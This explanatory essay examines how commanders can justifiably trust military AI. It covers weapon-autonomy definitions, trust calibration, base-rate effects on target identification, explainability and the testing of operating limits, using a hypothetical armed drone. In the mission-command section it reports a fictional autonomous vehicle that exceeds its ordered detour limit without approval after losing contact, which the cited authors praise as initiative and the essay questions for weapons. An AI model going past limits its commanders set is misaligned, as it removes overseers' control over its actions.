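# Justified trust in military AI: how commanders and operators can know what a system will do, and where its limits lie

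## Which military AI systems, and who has to trust them

Military artificial intelligence refers to machines that armed forces use for work that would normally require human intelligence, especially machines that learned to do that work from data. This definition is close to the one in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the main British rulebook on the subject. Some of these systems detect objects in surveillance video, some draft plans or schedule supplies, and some steer weapons. Trust matters most when a system's output affects the use of force, because the commander who orders the system into use and the operator who runs it are both responsible for what it hits, though neither of them built it.

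### Types of weapon system

Definitions usually start from the glossary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive's categories depend much more on who selects the target than on how sophisticated the machine is, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out.

An *automated* system has no entry in that glossary. The UK Ministry of Defence uses the word for systems that run with little human involvement but carry out only pre-programmed actions. A pressure-fuzed anti-tank mine is about the plainest case: enough weight on the plate sets it off, whether the weight belongs to a tank or a bus. (The American directive leaves mines out of its scope.)

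A *semi-autonomous* weapon system engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. It may perform other functions by itself, such as tracking and ranking potential targets, timing the shot and homing in. "Fire and forget" missiles are semi-autonomous. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, the gunner locks the seeker onto a vehicle, fires and takes cover while the missile guides itself.

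An *autonomous* weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a Lieber Institute article by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, describes how one fielded example, the Israeli Harpy, works. A crew can launch the Harpy into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack.

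*Operator-supervised* autonomous weapon systems are a subclass that also selects and engages targets without further input, but is designed to let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. One example is Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that many navies mount on warships to defend against incoming missiles. In its automatic mode, it fires without sailors approving each burst, though the sailors watching it can stop it.

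People often describe the same categories by the position of the human, who is "in the loop" for semi-autonomous systems, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for the rest. The border between semi-autonomous and autonomous is finer than these phrases suggest. In the U.S. Department of Defense glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. The same missile could therefore be a semi-autonomous weapon when an operator sends it at that formation and an autonomous one when an operator sends it to look for any tank of a given model.

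Two other kinds of system are not weapons, so the directive does not apply to them. *Decision-support systems* give people information, rankings or proposed actions and leave the decision to them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic has described the American military's use of its Claude model for intelligence analysis and operational planning. As of April 2026, no model of this kind was publicly known to be running inside an autonomous weapon, and Anthropic had refused to permit that use, saying such models were not yet reliable enough.

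An *agent* is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps using tools and memory. In January 2026, the Pentagon announced a project to bring agents into battle management, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (Defense One, 2026). The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. An agent that only drafts options is a form of decision support, but one that passes its own output to a weapon as an order is not. Both are called agents, so a force cannot tell from the label which kind it has bought.

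### Where the definitions are disputed

Countries have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. A UN group of government experts has worked on one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons. Its draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a human set the parameters of the target beforehand.

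The experts dropped "identify" in May 2025 and then restored it, but Sari argues in the Lieber Institute article that they should drop it again. In real targeting, people choose the category of target, build the profile that the sensor will match and set how close a match must be; the machine then does the matching. Identification is therefore never wholly the machine's work, and a test based on whether the machine "identifies" would lead to disputes over every system. Sari would instead ask who determines the specific object to be attacked, which is almost the same distinction that the American glossary makes.

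The choice of conjunction also affects which systems a definition covers. A U.S. Senate bill uses "identify, select, or engage" where the UN draft has "and". Taken alone, that "or" would cover the Javelin, which engages a target without further intervention after a human has picked it.

Britain and the United States also mean somewhat different things by "autonomous". The UK Ministry of Defence defines an autonomous system as one that takes a high-level goal and chooses among courses of action, so its individual actions may be unpredictable even when its overall activity is predictable. The Harpy easily meets the American definition, but whether it meets the British one is debatable, because matching a signal against a fixed library looks a lot like a pre-programmed action.

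American policy also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while British policy uses the phrase "meaningful human control". The American phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would define it by requiring that operators be able to supervise the system and intervene, and that the system give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. Read literally, these requirements would be hard to meet with a weapon that flies beyond radio contact, yet the same committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons.

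None of this will be settled soon. In November 2026, the 128 states in the UN convention agreed to spend two years "elaborating" an international instrument, after some objected to the word "negotiate" (AFP, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

### The example: a drone over a ten-kilometre square

The example used from here on is a hypothetical drone that carries a camera and one warhead. Its commander can send it to search an area ten kilometres by ten kilometres for armoured vehicles. Software scores each object in the camera's view by how closely it resembles the armoured vehicles in the software's training images, and the drone can attack when the score passes a set threshold.

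The drone has three modes. In the first, it sends the operator a picture and waits for approval to attack, which makes it semi-autonomous. In the second, it attacks unless the operator, watching the video, calls the attack off; this is operator-supervised autonomy. In the third, it flies without a radio link, so nobody can call off an attack. The commander in the example plans to use the second mode, but if the enemy jams the link in mid-flight, the drone will operate as it does in the third, even if its designers did not intend this.

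### From developer to operator

Before the drone reaches that commander it passes through several hands, and at each handover some knowledge stays behind.

The developers know which pictures trained the software, which ones they could not get, and why they set the threshold where they did. The testers receive a finished product. If nearly all the pictures were taken in summer, they may discover the gap only if somebody thinks to fly the software over snow. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that even people who understand how a learned system was developed may be unable to explain a particular decision, which is why it emphasises testing so heavily.

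Testers know how many flights they ran, over what ground and against which decoys, and they remember the odd failures. The lawyers who carry out the weapon review, a state's legal check on a new weapon, get a report that may give a detection rate without making clear that most flights were over open desert.

The lawyers, in turn, know the assumptions behind their opinion. They may have found the drone lawful assuming that nobody would use it near a town. The approving authority can read their conclusion without noticing that condition. In the United States, three senior officials serve as that authority for most autonomous weapons, and they review each system before development and again before fielding. They know which risks they accepted and who objected. The commander gets an approved drone, a manual and a trained crew, but may not learn about those risks or objections.

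The commander knows where the enemy is thought to be, which roads refugees are using, and what the attack is for, none of which anyone earlier in the chain could have known. The operator may have only the order and a screen, but once the drone is up, the operator is the one who sees the haze coming in and the video starting to stutter.

Both governments have issued requirements meant to close these gaps. The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires the armed services to train operators and commanders to understand what a system can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an adversary interferes. Commanders must use the system in keeping with its design, testing and approval, so they need to know what was tested and approved. The UK Ministry of Defence requires project teams to define the operating context and explain it to operators and to risk owners, the people who accept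 the remaining risk. When a system moves from development into use, a named senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept that risk.

These duties exist on paper, but the British ministry calls much of its rulebook an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. The ministry also allows security and intellectual property to limit what people may see, provided that they reach sufficient understanding some other way. A supplier can therefore legitimately withhold training data from a commander as a trade secret.

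### Legal rules and ethical principles

Whoever launches the drone is bound by the law of armed conflict, and three of its rules come up constantly:

- **Distinction:** attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm to be expected from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
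- **Precautions in attack:** those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a lawful one, and must take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

The American and British governments have each adopted five ethical principles for military AI, in addition to their legal obligations. The American principles date from 2020, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) dates the British ones to 2022.

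| United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|
| Responsible: personnel use judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI | Responsibility: humans are clearly accountable for outcomes, with defined means of control |
| Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge act early against unexpected bias and harm |
| Traceable: relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data | Understanding: relevant people understand the system and its outputs, and the design helps them to |
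| Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life | Reliability: systems are demonstrably reliable, robust and secure |
| Governable: people can disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves | Human-centricity: teams assess the good and bad effects on everyone concerned |

The American and British principles match well in the first four rows. They don't in the last, although Britain's call for defined means of control partly overlaps with "governable". For the drone's commander, the American wording of "reliable" is probably the most useful line in the table, because it limits the promise of testing to stated uses.

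It is unclear how much force the American list still has. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 names "responsible AI" among the "blockers" the department wants to remove, according to Defense One. But the 2023 version of the directive containing the principles was still in effect in March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service last updated its briefing. The new strategy also does not discuss trust between operators and machines, according to *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. An analyst quoted there asked whether users would need a separate effort to test an AI system's results before relying on them for decisions.

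### What the commander would want to know before launch

For the drone, that worry breaks down into questions that somebody could in principle answer:

- If an armoured vehicle is in the square, how likely is the drone to find it in this terrain, at this hour and in this weather?
- How often does the software take something else for an armoured vehicle? A tractor, a school bus, a wreck and a friendly troop carrier are different mistakes with different costs.
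- Did the testers try conditions like today's, including smoke, camouflage nets and decoys?
- Will it stay inside the square, and stop when its time is up?
- What does it do if the enemy jams the radio link or its satellite navigation?
- How many seconds does the operator have to call off an attack, and is that enough to recognise a mistake?
- Can it register civilians standing beside a genuine target, or a crew trying to surrender?
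- Has anyone changed the software since the tests?
- Who accepted the remaining risk, and with what restrictions on use?

Often no single person in the chain has all the information needed to predict what a system will do. Suppose the testers found that the software mistakes one harmless vehicle in a thousand for an armoured one. On average, a full search would produce 0.02 false identifications over farmland with 20 harmless vehicles in the search area, and two over a road out of a besieged town with 2,000 cars on it. Before launch, the commander needs the error rate from the testers and the number of cars from their own intelligence staff.

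## What it means to trust a system with good reason

Trust in military AI can mean a system's reliability, a person's belief about that reliability, the decision to rely on the system, or the kind of trust people place in one another. A commander can have any of these without the others.

Reliability is how often a system does a stated task properly, whatever anyone thinks of it. It is never a single number, because it depends on the conditions and the user. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood gives the example of a rifle, which will jam more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often in either place if the soldier knows how to keep the breech clean. Reliability also differs from predictability. Anti-radiation missiles generally lock onto the strongest radio source in front of them and cannot tell a military transmitter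 from a civilian one. A crew that fires one where both are transmitting can predict the mistake.

Trust is distinct from beliefs about a system's reliability and from what people do about those beliefs. Lee and See's much-cited review *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. It treats reliance as behaviour. An operator may leave a trusted drone in its case because there is no time to launch it, or launch one they doubt because those are the orders.

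Trust between people usually involves goodwill as well as competence, which is why a person can betray it. A drone can fail but cannot betray anyone, so Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, use the word "trust" for expectations about a machine's performance, without assuming anything about its motives. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, likewise identify a type of trust that depends only on judgments of predictability or reliability, and so can apply to any artefact.

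The two kinds do get mixed together. A retired French colonel told Balis and O'Neill that the French Army's parachute regiments lost confidence in their parachutes when the army began packing them by machine. It helped to insist that the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed. One safe landing is almost no evidence about a failure rate of, say, one in 10,000, but the requirement gave the supervisor a very strong reason to check the machine.

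Relying on trust is "almost absent from regulatory discussions", according to *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems* (McFarland, 2022). States talk about human control instead. But human control also requires trust. In the drone's supervised mode, the commander relies on a radio link and on the operator's eyes, and if the enemy jams the link, the commander can rely only on the software.

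### Calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and may lead to misuse, in which people rely on the system where they should not. Undertrust, which they call "distrust", falls short of those capabilities and may lead to disuse, in which people reject help they could have used. Because a commander has to act, calibrated trust means relying on the system as much as its performance in the current conditions warrants.

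Overtrust in combat can kill the wrong people. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries running in automated mode shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aviators (Clark and McLemore, 2019, *The Devil You Know*). The batteries then switched to a mode in which an operator had to order each shot, and the shootings of friendly aircraft stopped. Clark and McLemore add that this change might not have been possible against a stronger enemy. Undertrust is also dangerous, because a crew that insists on confirming every incoming missile by hand may lose what it is defending. With the drone, undertrust might mean sending soldiers to search the square on foot.

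Lee and See want trust to be more than right on average. It should also have *resolution*, so that a large change in capability produces a large change in trust, and *specificity*, so that people trust particular functions at particular moments rather than the whole machine all the time. To see why, suppose the drone still misidentifies one harmless vehicle in a thousand, and the search area also holds one armoured vehicle, which the drone has a 90% chance of identifying.

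| Search area | Harmless vehicles | Expected correct identifications | Expected false identifications | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 20 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Large village | 200 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Road out of a besieged town | 2,000 | 0.9 | 2 | 31% |

The software is the same in all three rows. An operator who assumed that 55% of identifications were correct would be right for the three areas combined, but would undertrust the drone over the farmland and the village and overtrust it over the road.

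### When relying on a system pays

How high does the share have to be? Suppose that acting on a correct output gains B, acting on a wrong one costs L, and doing nothing gains and costs nothing. If the output has a probability *p* of being correct, acting on it yields on average *p*B − (1 − *p*)L. That is positive when *p*B is greater than (1 − *p*)L, which rearranges to:

*p* > L / (L + B)

If a wrong attack is 19 times as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold for relying on the system's output is a 95% chance that it is correct. If a wrong attack is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. But if the output only prompts someone to look again with a second camera, a mistaken prompt may do no more harm than a correct one does good, in which case 50% is enough. It can therefore be reasonable to rely on the same software for one purpose but not for another.

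The drone meets a 95% threshold over farmland but not over the village or the road. With these error rates, it just meets the threshold when a square contains about 47 harmless vehicles. A commander can use this figure because intelligence staff can estimate whether a square contains more or fewer than that, whereas nobody can answer whether the drone is trustworthy.

The probability has to come from evidence about the conditions, not from the score on the operator's screen. Balis and O'Neill warn against taking a machine's own confidence at face value, and cite a report that a US Air Force targeting program had a supposed success rate of 90% but an actual rate closer to 25%. Neither rate would meet a 95% threshold, but if a task required only 80%, the supposed rate would wrongly qualify the system.

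The formula treats every mistake as equally bad, though hitting a school bus is far worse than hitting an abandoned tractor. It compares using the drone with doing nothing, when the real alternative may be a patrol or an artillery barrage. It also doesn't account for whether mistakes happen separately or together. A flaw in shared software can make every drone in a fleet attack the same kind of wrong target on the same day.

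The most serious omission is the law. A commander may not trade legal duties against military gains, but in the formula a big enough B can justify almost anything. If the benefit of destroying the vehicle were nineteen times the harm from a mistake, the threshold would drop to 5%, and the commander could attack something that was very probably a bus. The duty to verify targets rules this out however valuable the target, and attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must presume that the person is. Proportionality does weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but it covers only incidental harm from an attack on a lawful target. It does not permit a gamble on whether the target is lawful. So a commander can use the formula only as a further check on attacks that the law already allows.

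### Trust as a matter of degree

William Boothby, a retired deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asked in an article for the Lieber Institute, *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), whether trustworthiness is absolute or a matter of degree. If it is absolute, he reasons, a state should not buy any system that falls short of it. He thinks states will more likely treat it as a matter of degree, and may then need to set thresholds for different uses so that testers have something to measure a system against. On a scale of zero to ten, most uses of force would probably need a high or very high mark, and a decision to use nuclear weapons might need a ten.

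British policy already treats trust as a matter of degree. The UK Ministry of Defence requires confidence in a system to be proportionate to how much people rely on it, and accepts that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour even in the conditions an AI was designed for. But the ministry's rulebook expressly provides no scale of dependability. Project teams must define performance targets for each system, and risk owners must judge whether the evidence is adequate. This approach is flexible, but it allows two risk owners to reach opposite conclusions about the same drone from the same test report without either breaking a rule.

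Boothby's ten requires certainty, but L / (L + B) reaches 100% only if the loss is infinite, and no finite number of tests can show that a system is always right. Demanding a ten in effect bans reliance on the machine for that decision, and it would be clearer to state it as a ban.

### Whether trust requires an explanation

Software that learned from data is often a "black box": people can see what goes in and what comes out, but cannot follow what happens in between. With deep learning it is often impossible to trace why a model flagged a particular target, as an article on The Forge, an Australian defence website, puts the problem for commanders. Many people conclude that nobody should trust such a system with force. Set out in full, their argument goes roughly like this:

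1. Commanders should use force through a system only if they have good reason to expect correct outputs in the conditions at hand.
2. Success in tests gives them good reason only if whatever produced the right answers in the tests will also produce right answers in the field.
3. Nobody can know this without an explanation of how the system turns its inputs into outputs.
4. Nobody has such an explanation for systems built on deep neural networks.
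5. So nobody has good reason to trust those systems with force.

The argument applies to the drone, but not to every autonomous weapon. Wood (2024) points out in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that many of those in service contain little or no AI. The Harpy matches radar signals against a library, which is easy enough to explain.

The premise about commanders is hard to deny. Boothby gives the best reason for accepting the premise about tests, which is that a system may be reaching "right answers for wrong reasons" and may later apply the same logic with disastrous results. The UK Ministry of Defence largely concedes that explanations are lacking, but denies that they are necessary. In paragraph 60 of its directive, JSP 936, it says that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems", and that testing can establish the overall level of risk even when nobody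 can explain any single operation.

Suppose that nearly all the drone's training pictures of armoured vehicles came from army ranges, where the vehicles' tracks had churned up the ground, while the civilian vehicles stood on tarmac. The software might have learned to recognise churned ground. It would still work well on another army range, but over farmland in ploughing season it might mistake one tractor in five for an armoured vehicle, and the commander would have found no warning of this in the test report. If five of the 20 harmless vehicles in the square are tractors at work, the expected number of false identifications rises from 0.02 to about 1, and the share of identifications that are correct falls from 98% to 47%.

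This is Boothby's worry, and it shows that a good test score is not enough by itself. But the premise that only an explanation will do is too strong. An engineer could find the flaw with a tool that highlights the parts of a picture that most affect the score, if the highlights fell on the mud. A tester who had no idea how the software works could also find it by flying the drone over tractors in ploughed fields and tanks on tarmac. The commander needs good reason to think that the tests covered whatever matters about today's conditions. Explanations help with that mainly by suggesting which tests to run, and a ministry that relies on paragraph 60 is relying on someone having thought to test cases like the tractors.

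Balis and O'Neill call an explanation "a story about a decision", and a compelling story can be false. Wood argues that explainability mostly serves designers and the people who investigate odd behaviour. Someone deploying a weapon needs to know when it will work and when it won't, which training can teach without going into why. He also worries that explanations will encourage overtrust by making a system seem safer than it is. For the drone's operator, who may have a few seconds to call off an attack, the instruction "do not use over ploughed land" is more useful than a coloured overlay.

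How a system works internally still matters under paragraph 60. Elsewhere in the directive, the UK Ministry of Defence lists opaque behaviour among the risks that teams must weigh before choosing AI over existing technology, and requires them to work out how much understanding each group of people needs. Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust in automation: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. Trust that rests on only one tends to be fragile. If the drone attacks a tractor, a commander with only test scores cannot tell whether to stop using it only over ploughed fields or altogether.

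### The comparison with people

A common reply is that people are also opaque and make mistakes. Nobody can inspect the reasoning of a gunner or a dog, yet armies rely on both. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that assault dogs and human combatants "may both be highly reliable" even though either might do something unexpected.

Boothby accepts that people err, and that they probably err more as war speeds up. He suggests that others can identify and understand a person's mistake, forgive it and learn from it, but that with AI it may be impossible to find out what went wrong, at least in time. In that case, nobody learns the lesson or can say who was responsible.

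This is only partly convincing. A soldier's account of why he fired may be confused or self-serving, and nobody can put him back in the same moment to check. Engineers who have kept the drone's video can run it through the same software repeatedly, changing one detail at a time. Boothby's case is stronger on two other points. Armies have long experience of what makes people unreliable, such as fear and lack of sleep, whereas a neural network may fail because of something no one would think to worry about, such as mud. A fault in the drone's software is also present in every copy, whereas gunners don't usually share one another's bad habits.

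*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a force should compare people using autonomous weapons with people using other weapons, since a machine never fights without a crew behind it. Similarly, where AI replaces or supplements an existing approach, the UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be appropriate to show that the AI is "Globally At Least Equivalent", meaning that it does at least as well overall as what it replaces.

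A drone that makes fewer mistakes than human observers overall can still make more in some settings. Suppose observers misidentify five in every thousand harmless vehicles, both in open country and in towns, while the drone misidentifies one in open country and eight in towns. Over a thousand harmless vehicles in each setting, the drone makes nine mistakes and the observers make ten, but replacing the observers with the drone would put people in towns in more danger. A team could avoid this by requiring the drone to match the observers in each setting, or by keeping it out of towns.

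A system can also outperform humans without being good enough. If observers are right 85% of the time, the drone is right 90% of the time, and the threshold for an attack is 95%, neither should trigger an attack alone, even though the drone is more accurate. The ministry's condition that the existing targets be acceptable guards against this problem, provided that somebody checks them instead of assuming that the army's previous practice was acceptable.

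### Whether mission command can extend to machines

Western armies have a well-developed practice of relying on subordinates whom nobody is watching. Under *mission command*, which NATO has adopted as its overall command philosophy, commanders state what they want to achieve and why, set limits, and let subordinates decide how to do it. This approach rests on mutual trust. Could a commander treat the drone as one more subordinate?

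Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think that much of mission command can carry over. They review its principles using Bunker's 2020 assessment. Competence and the acceptance of risk can apply to machines. Shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative apply only in some contexts. Mutual trust does not apply, because a commander can gain confidence in a machine but the machine cannot return it. They argue that one-way confidence is enough for effective teamwork, and propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command".

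An experiment that Lee and See describe suggests that people already distinguish between trusting a colleague and trusting a machine. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator but was really the same controller. Those who thought that others saw them as less trustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed colleague, but no more or less likely to delegate to the machine. One explanation is that people feel they share responsibility when they delegate to a colleague but keep all of it when they delegate to a machine.

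Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route, puts concealment ahead of speed, and orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour without approval, and the commander approves the decision once contact returns. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show.

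Going past a limit after losing contact may be acceptable for an ambulance, but in a weapon it is the behaviour a commander has most reason to fear. If the enemy jammed a drone's link just as an armoured column drove 300 metres out of its search square, a lieutenant in the drone's place who knew the purpose of the attack might follow the column. The lieutenant would have to answer for that decision if there turned out to be a village there. If the drone followed, it would be searching ground where nobody had counted the harmless vehicles, so the commander's reason for relying on it would no longer hold. The commander can let the drone choose its height, speed and search pattern, but the area, time limit and type of target have to stay as ordered, especially when the link is down.

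## Operating limits: how they are found, stated and enforced

An order to stay inside a search area protects people only if the drone works properly in that area. The conditions its designers had in mind, such as daylight over open country in any season, are its *operational design domain*. The subset of those conditions in which testers showed that it performs acceptably, perhaps only dry summer days, is its *operating envelope*. The actual conditions on the day of an attack may include haze, tractors and enemy jamming.

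The UK Ministry of Defence uses the term "approved ODD" (operational design domain) for the conditions in which tests have demonstrated acceptable performance. This could easily be confused with the design domain itself, which can include untested conditions. For example, a drone's design domain may include snow because its specification says "all seasons", even though nobody has ever flown the drone over snow. An officer who reads only the specification will think that snow is covered.

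The conditions on the day are the hardest to determine, because the enemy partly chooses them. If enemy troops learn that the drone misses vehicles under camouflage nets in haze, they will hang nets and light fires to create haze. Average performance in tests can therefore overstate performance in the field, even if the testers sampled the local weather in the right proportions. The risk that the enemy will exploit known limits also gives a force a reason to keep the envelope secret, which makes it harder to tell everyone who needs to know.

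### Adapting civil technology

Military use often differs most from what a system was designed for when the system was developed for civilians. When the UK Ministry of Defence buys a civil robot or autonomous system that contains AI, it requires the project team to identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the system was designed for and those of military use. The team must then test the AI to find out where its performance drops, paying particular attention to what an adversary might do.

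If the drone's recognition software began as a product for counting traffic, it would have learned from pictures, taken at a steady height, of drivers with no reason to hide. Military use would add low camera angles, smoke, nets, decoys, burnt-out vehicles and jamming. The supplier may have results that the army can extend for some of these, such as the camera angle. Decoys have no civil counterpart, so the army has to produce its own results for them.

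In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) think civil technology is clearly relevant to defence, since some of it already meets dependability requirements as strict as military ones. For them, the central engineering question is what to add, test or harden for conditions that civilian developers never had to anticipate.

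The British duty, however, applies only to robotic and autonomous systems. For digital systems such as planning software, the ministry only recommends that teams identify the design domain, and it does not mention a military delta. Another rule partly makes up for this. Before anyone reuses an existing model, the risk owner must have enough information about its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses to understand the risk. But a supplier that has tested the software only in an office can list every weakness it found and still not know how the software performs when an enemy feeds it false reports.

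### Mapping the limits

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because a small change in the input can change the output and partly because the models have so many parameters. The same problems make it hard to generalise from any one test. Testers can instead identify the conditions in which the system works, those in which it doesn't, and those in which its performance is unknown.

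They start by listing the factors that could affect performance. For the drone, these might be terrain, weather, camera angle, jamming, decoys and camouflage, the type of target, and the presence of civilians. If each of these seven factors has four settings, there are 16,384 (4⁷) combinations, far too many to test in flight.

The next step is to choose a sample of combinations to fly. There are thousands of combinations but only 336 pairs of settings, such as haze with nets or woodland with jamming. Each flight covers 21 pairs at once, so a few dozen well-chosen flights can include every pair. Pairs matter because the drone may cope with haze and with nets but not with both together. This method can miss a fault that occurs only when three factors coincide. A single flight per pair will also reveal only gross failures, since measuring an error rate takes many more flights.

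Testers then look for the conditions in which performance drops. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends automated boundary searches, which run a simulation repeatedly to find where the results change quickly. Suppose that in simulation the drone finds 90% of armoured vehicles when its camera looks down at 60 degrees, but only 40% at 20 degrees. The search software next runs the simulation at 40 degrees, where the drone finds 89%, so the drop must come at a shallower angle. The drone finds 62% at 30 degrees and 86% at 35. After five batches of simulated flights, instead of the 41 needed to test every degree, the testers know to concentrate their real flights between 30 and 35 degrees.

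A search like this is only as good as the simulation, as the department acknowledges. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, reported some expected differences from simulated results when AI flew a real fighter jet. The UK Ministry of Defence adds that an AI may pick up on different features of synthetic data than a person would. If the simulated fields have no mud, the search will not reveal that the drone mistakes tractors on ploughed land for armoured vehicles.

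The ministry requires tests across the whole design domain, including its boundary and realistic edge cases. Teams must also show that the drone behaves safely beyond the boundary, when it can't find its target.

The results might look like the table below. In this example, the army wants the drone to find at least 85% of armoured vehicles and to misidentify no more than two harmless vehicles in every thousand.

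| Conditions | Armoured vehicles found | Harmless vehicles misidentified per 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry open country, clear air, steep camera angle | 90% | 1 | Acceptable |
| The same, but in haze | 87% | 1 | Acceptable |
| The same, but with targets under nets | 86% | 1 | Acceptable |
| The same, but with both haze and nets | 52% | 1 | Misses too many targets |
| The same, but with the camera at 30 degrees | 64% | 4 | Fails on both counts |
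| Tractors on ploughed fields | 90% | 200 | Too many misidentified |
| Town, clear air, steep camera angle | 88% | 8 | Too many misidentified |
| Satellite navigation jammed | Simulated only | Simulated only | Unproven |
| Snow | Never tested | Never tested | Unknown |

When it fails in haze with nets, the drone mostly wastes its flight, but a commander who took the lack of reports as proof that a road was clear could send a convoy into an ambush. Over ploughed fields, it would attack farmers. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems suggests certifying a system task by task, much as people gain qualifications one at a time. The army could then approve the drone to attack only over dry open country, and to report what it sees over ploughed fields, where soldiers would check each report.

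Leaving the snow row blank is more useful than filling it in by analogy, perhaps with sand. The ministry recommends measuring how much of the design domain the tests covered. That figure is also useful, but it reflects only the factors somebody thought to list. Before someone thought of soil, the testers would have included the ploughed fields in the first row and could have reported full coverage.

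### When the limit lies in the setting

As the road out of the besieged town showed, the drone can leave its operating envelope even if the weather, the ground and the software stay the same, because the mix of objects matters as well. Two rates describe a detector. *Sensitivity* is the share of real targets that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of other objects that it correctly leaves alone. Take a detector with 95% for both, and show it 10,000 objects:

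| Real targets among 10,000 objects | Targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (half) | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 95 | 495 | 16% |

People often overlook this *base-rate* effect, because "95% accurate" sounds like a property of the machine alone.

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds that a flagged object is a target = odds before the flag × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

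Here the last term is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, so even odds become 19 to 1, a probability of 95%, while odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, or 16%. To raise that 16% to 95% without losing sensitivity, the engineers would have to reduce false flags from one harmless object in 20 to about one in 2,000.

For the drone over dry open country, the multiplier is 0.9 / 0.001, or 900. Dividing that by 19, for the 95% threshold, gives the same limit as before, about 47 harmless vehicles for each armoured one. In the town, the drone finds 88% of armoured vehicles and misidentifies eight in a thousand harmless ones, so the multiplier falls to 110 and the limit to five. Towns usually have more harmless vehicles, and more that are easily mistaken for armoured ones, so the limit is both lower and more likely to be exceeded.

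A test report can mislead even when every figure in it is correct. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that developers may need to over-represent rare objects in their data so that a model learns to recognise them. That is sensible for training, but if half the pictures in the final test also show armoured vehicles, the testers can truthfully report that 95% of flags were correct, when the share would be much lower in an area where one vehicle in a hundred is armoured. The commander's staff need the sensitivity and specificity separately, so that they can work out how many flags are likely to be correct for the mix of vehicles they expect.

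A second look can help a great deal if it fails for different reasons than the first. If a second sensor with the same rates and independent mistakes agreed with the first, the 16% would rise to 78%, and agreement from a third would raise it to 99%. Running the same software three times on the same muddy tractor would probably repeat the mistake.

### How limits reach commanders and operators

Developers can record what they know about a model's limits in a *model card*, a short document covering the model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. Britain's Defence AI Centre provides templates in its *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. But a model is only one part of a weapon. Teams also need *system cards*, which cover risks across the whole system and the environment it works in, according to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary of the handbook. *Assurance of Third-Party AI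 Systems for UK National Security* (2024), by CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, offers a system card template for AI that the government buys from outside suppliers.

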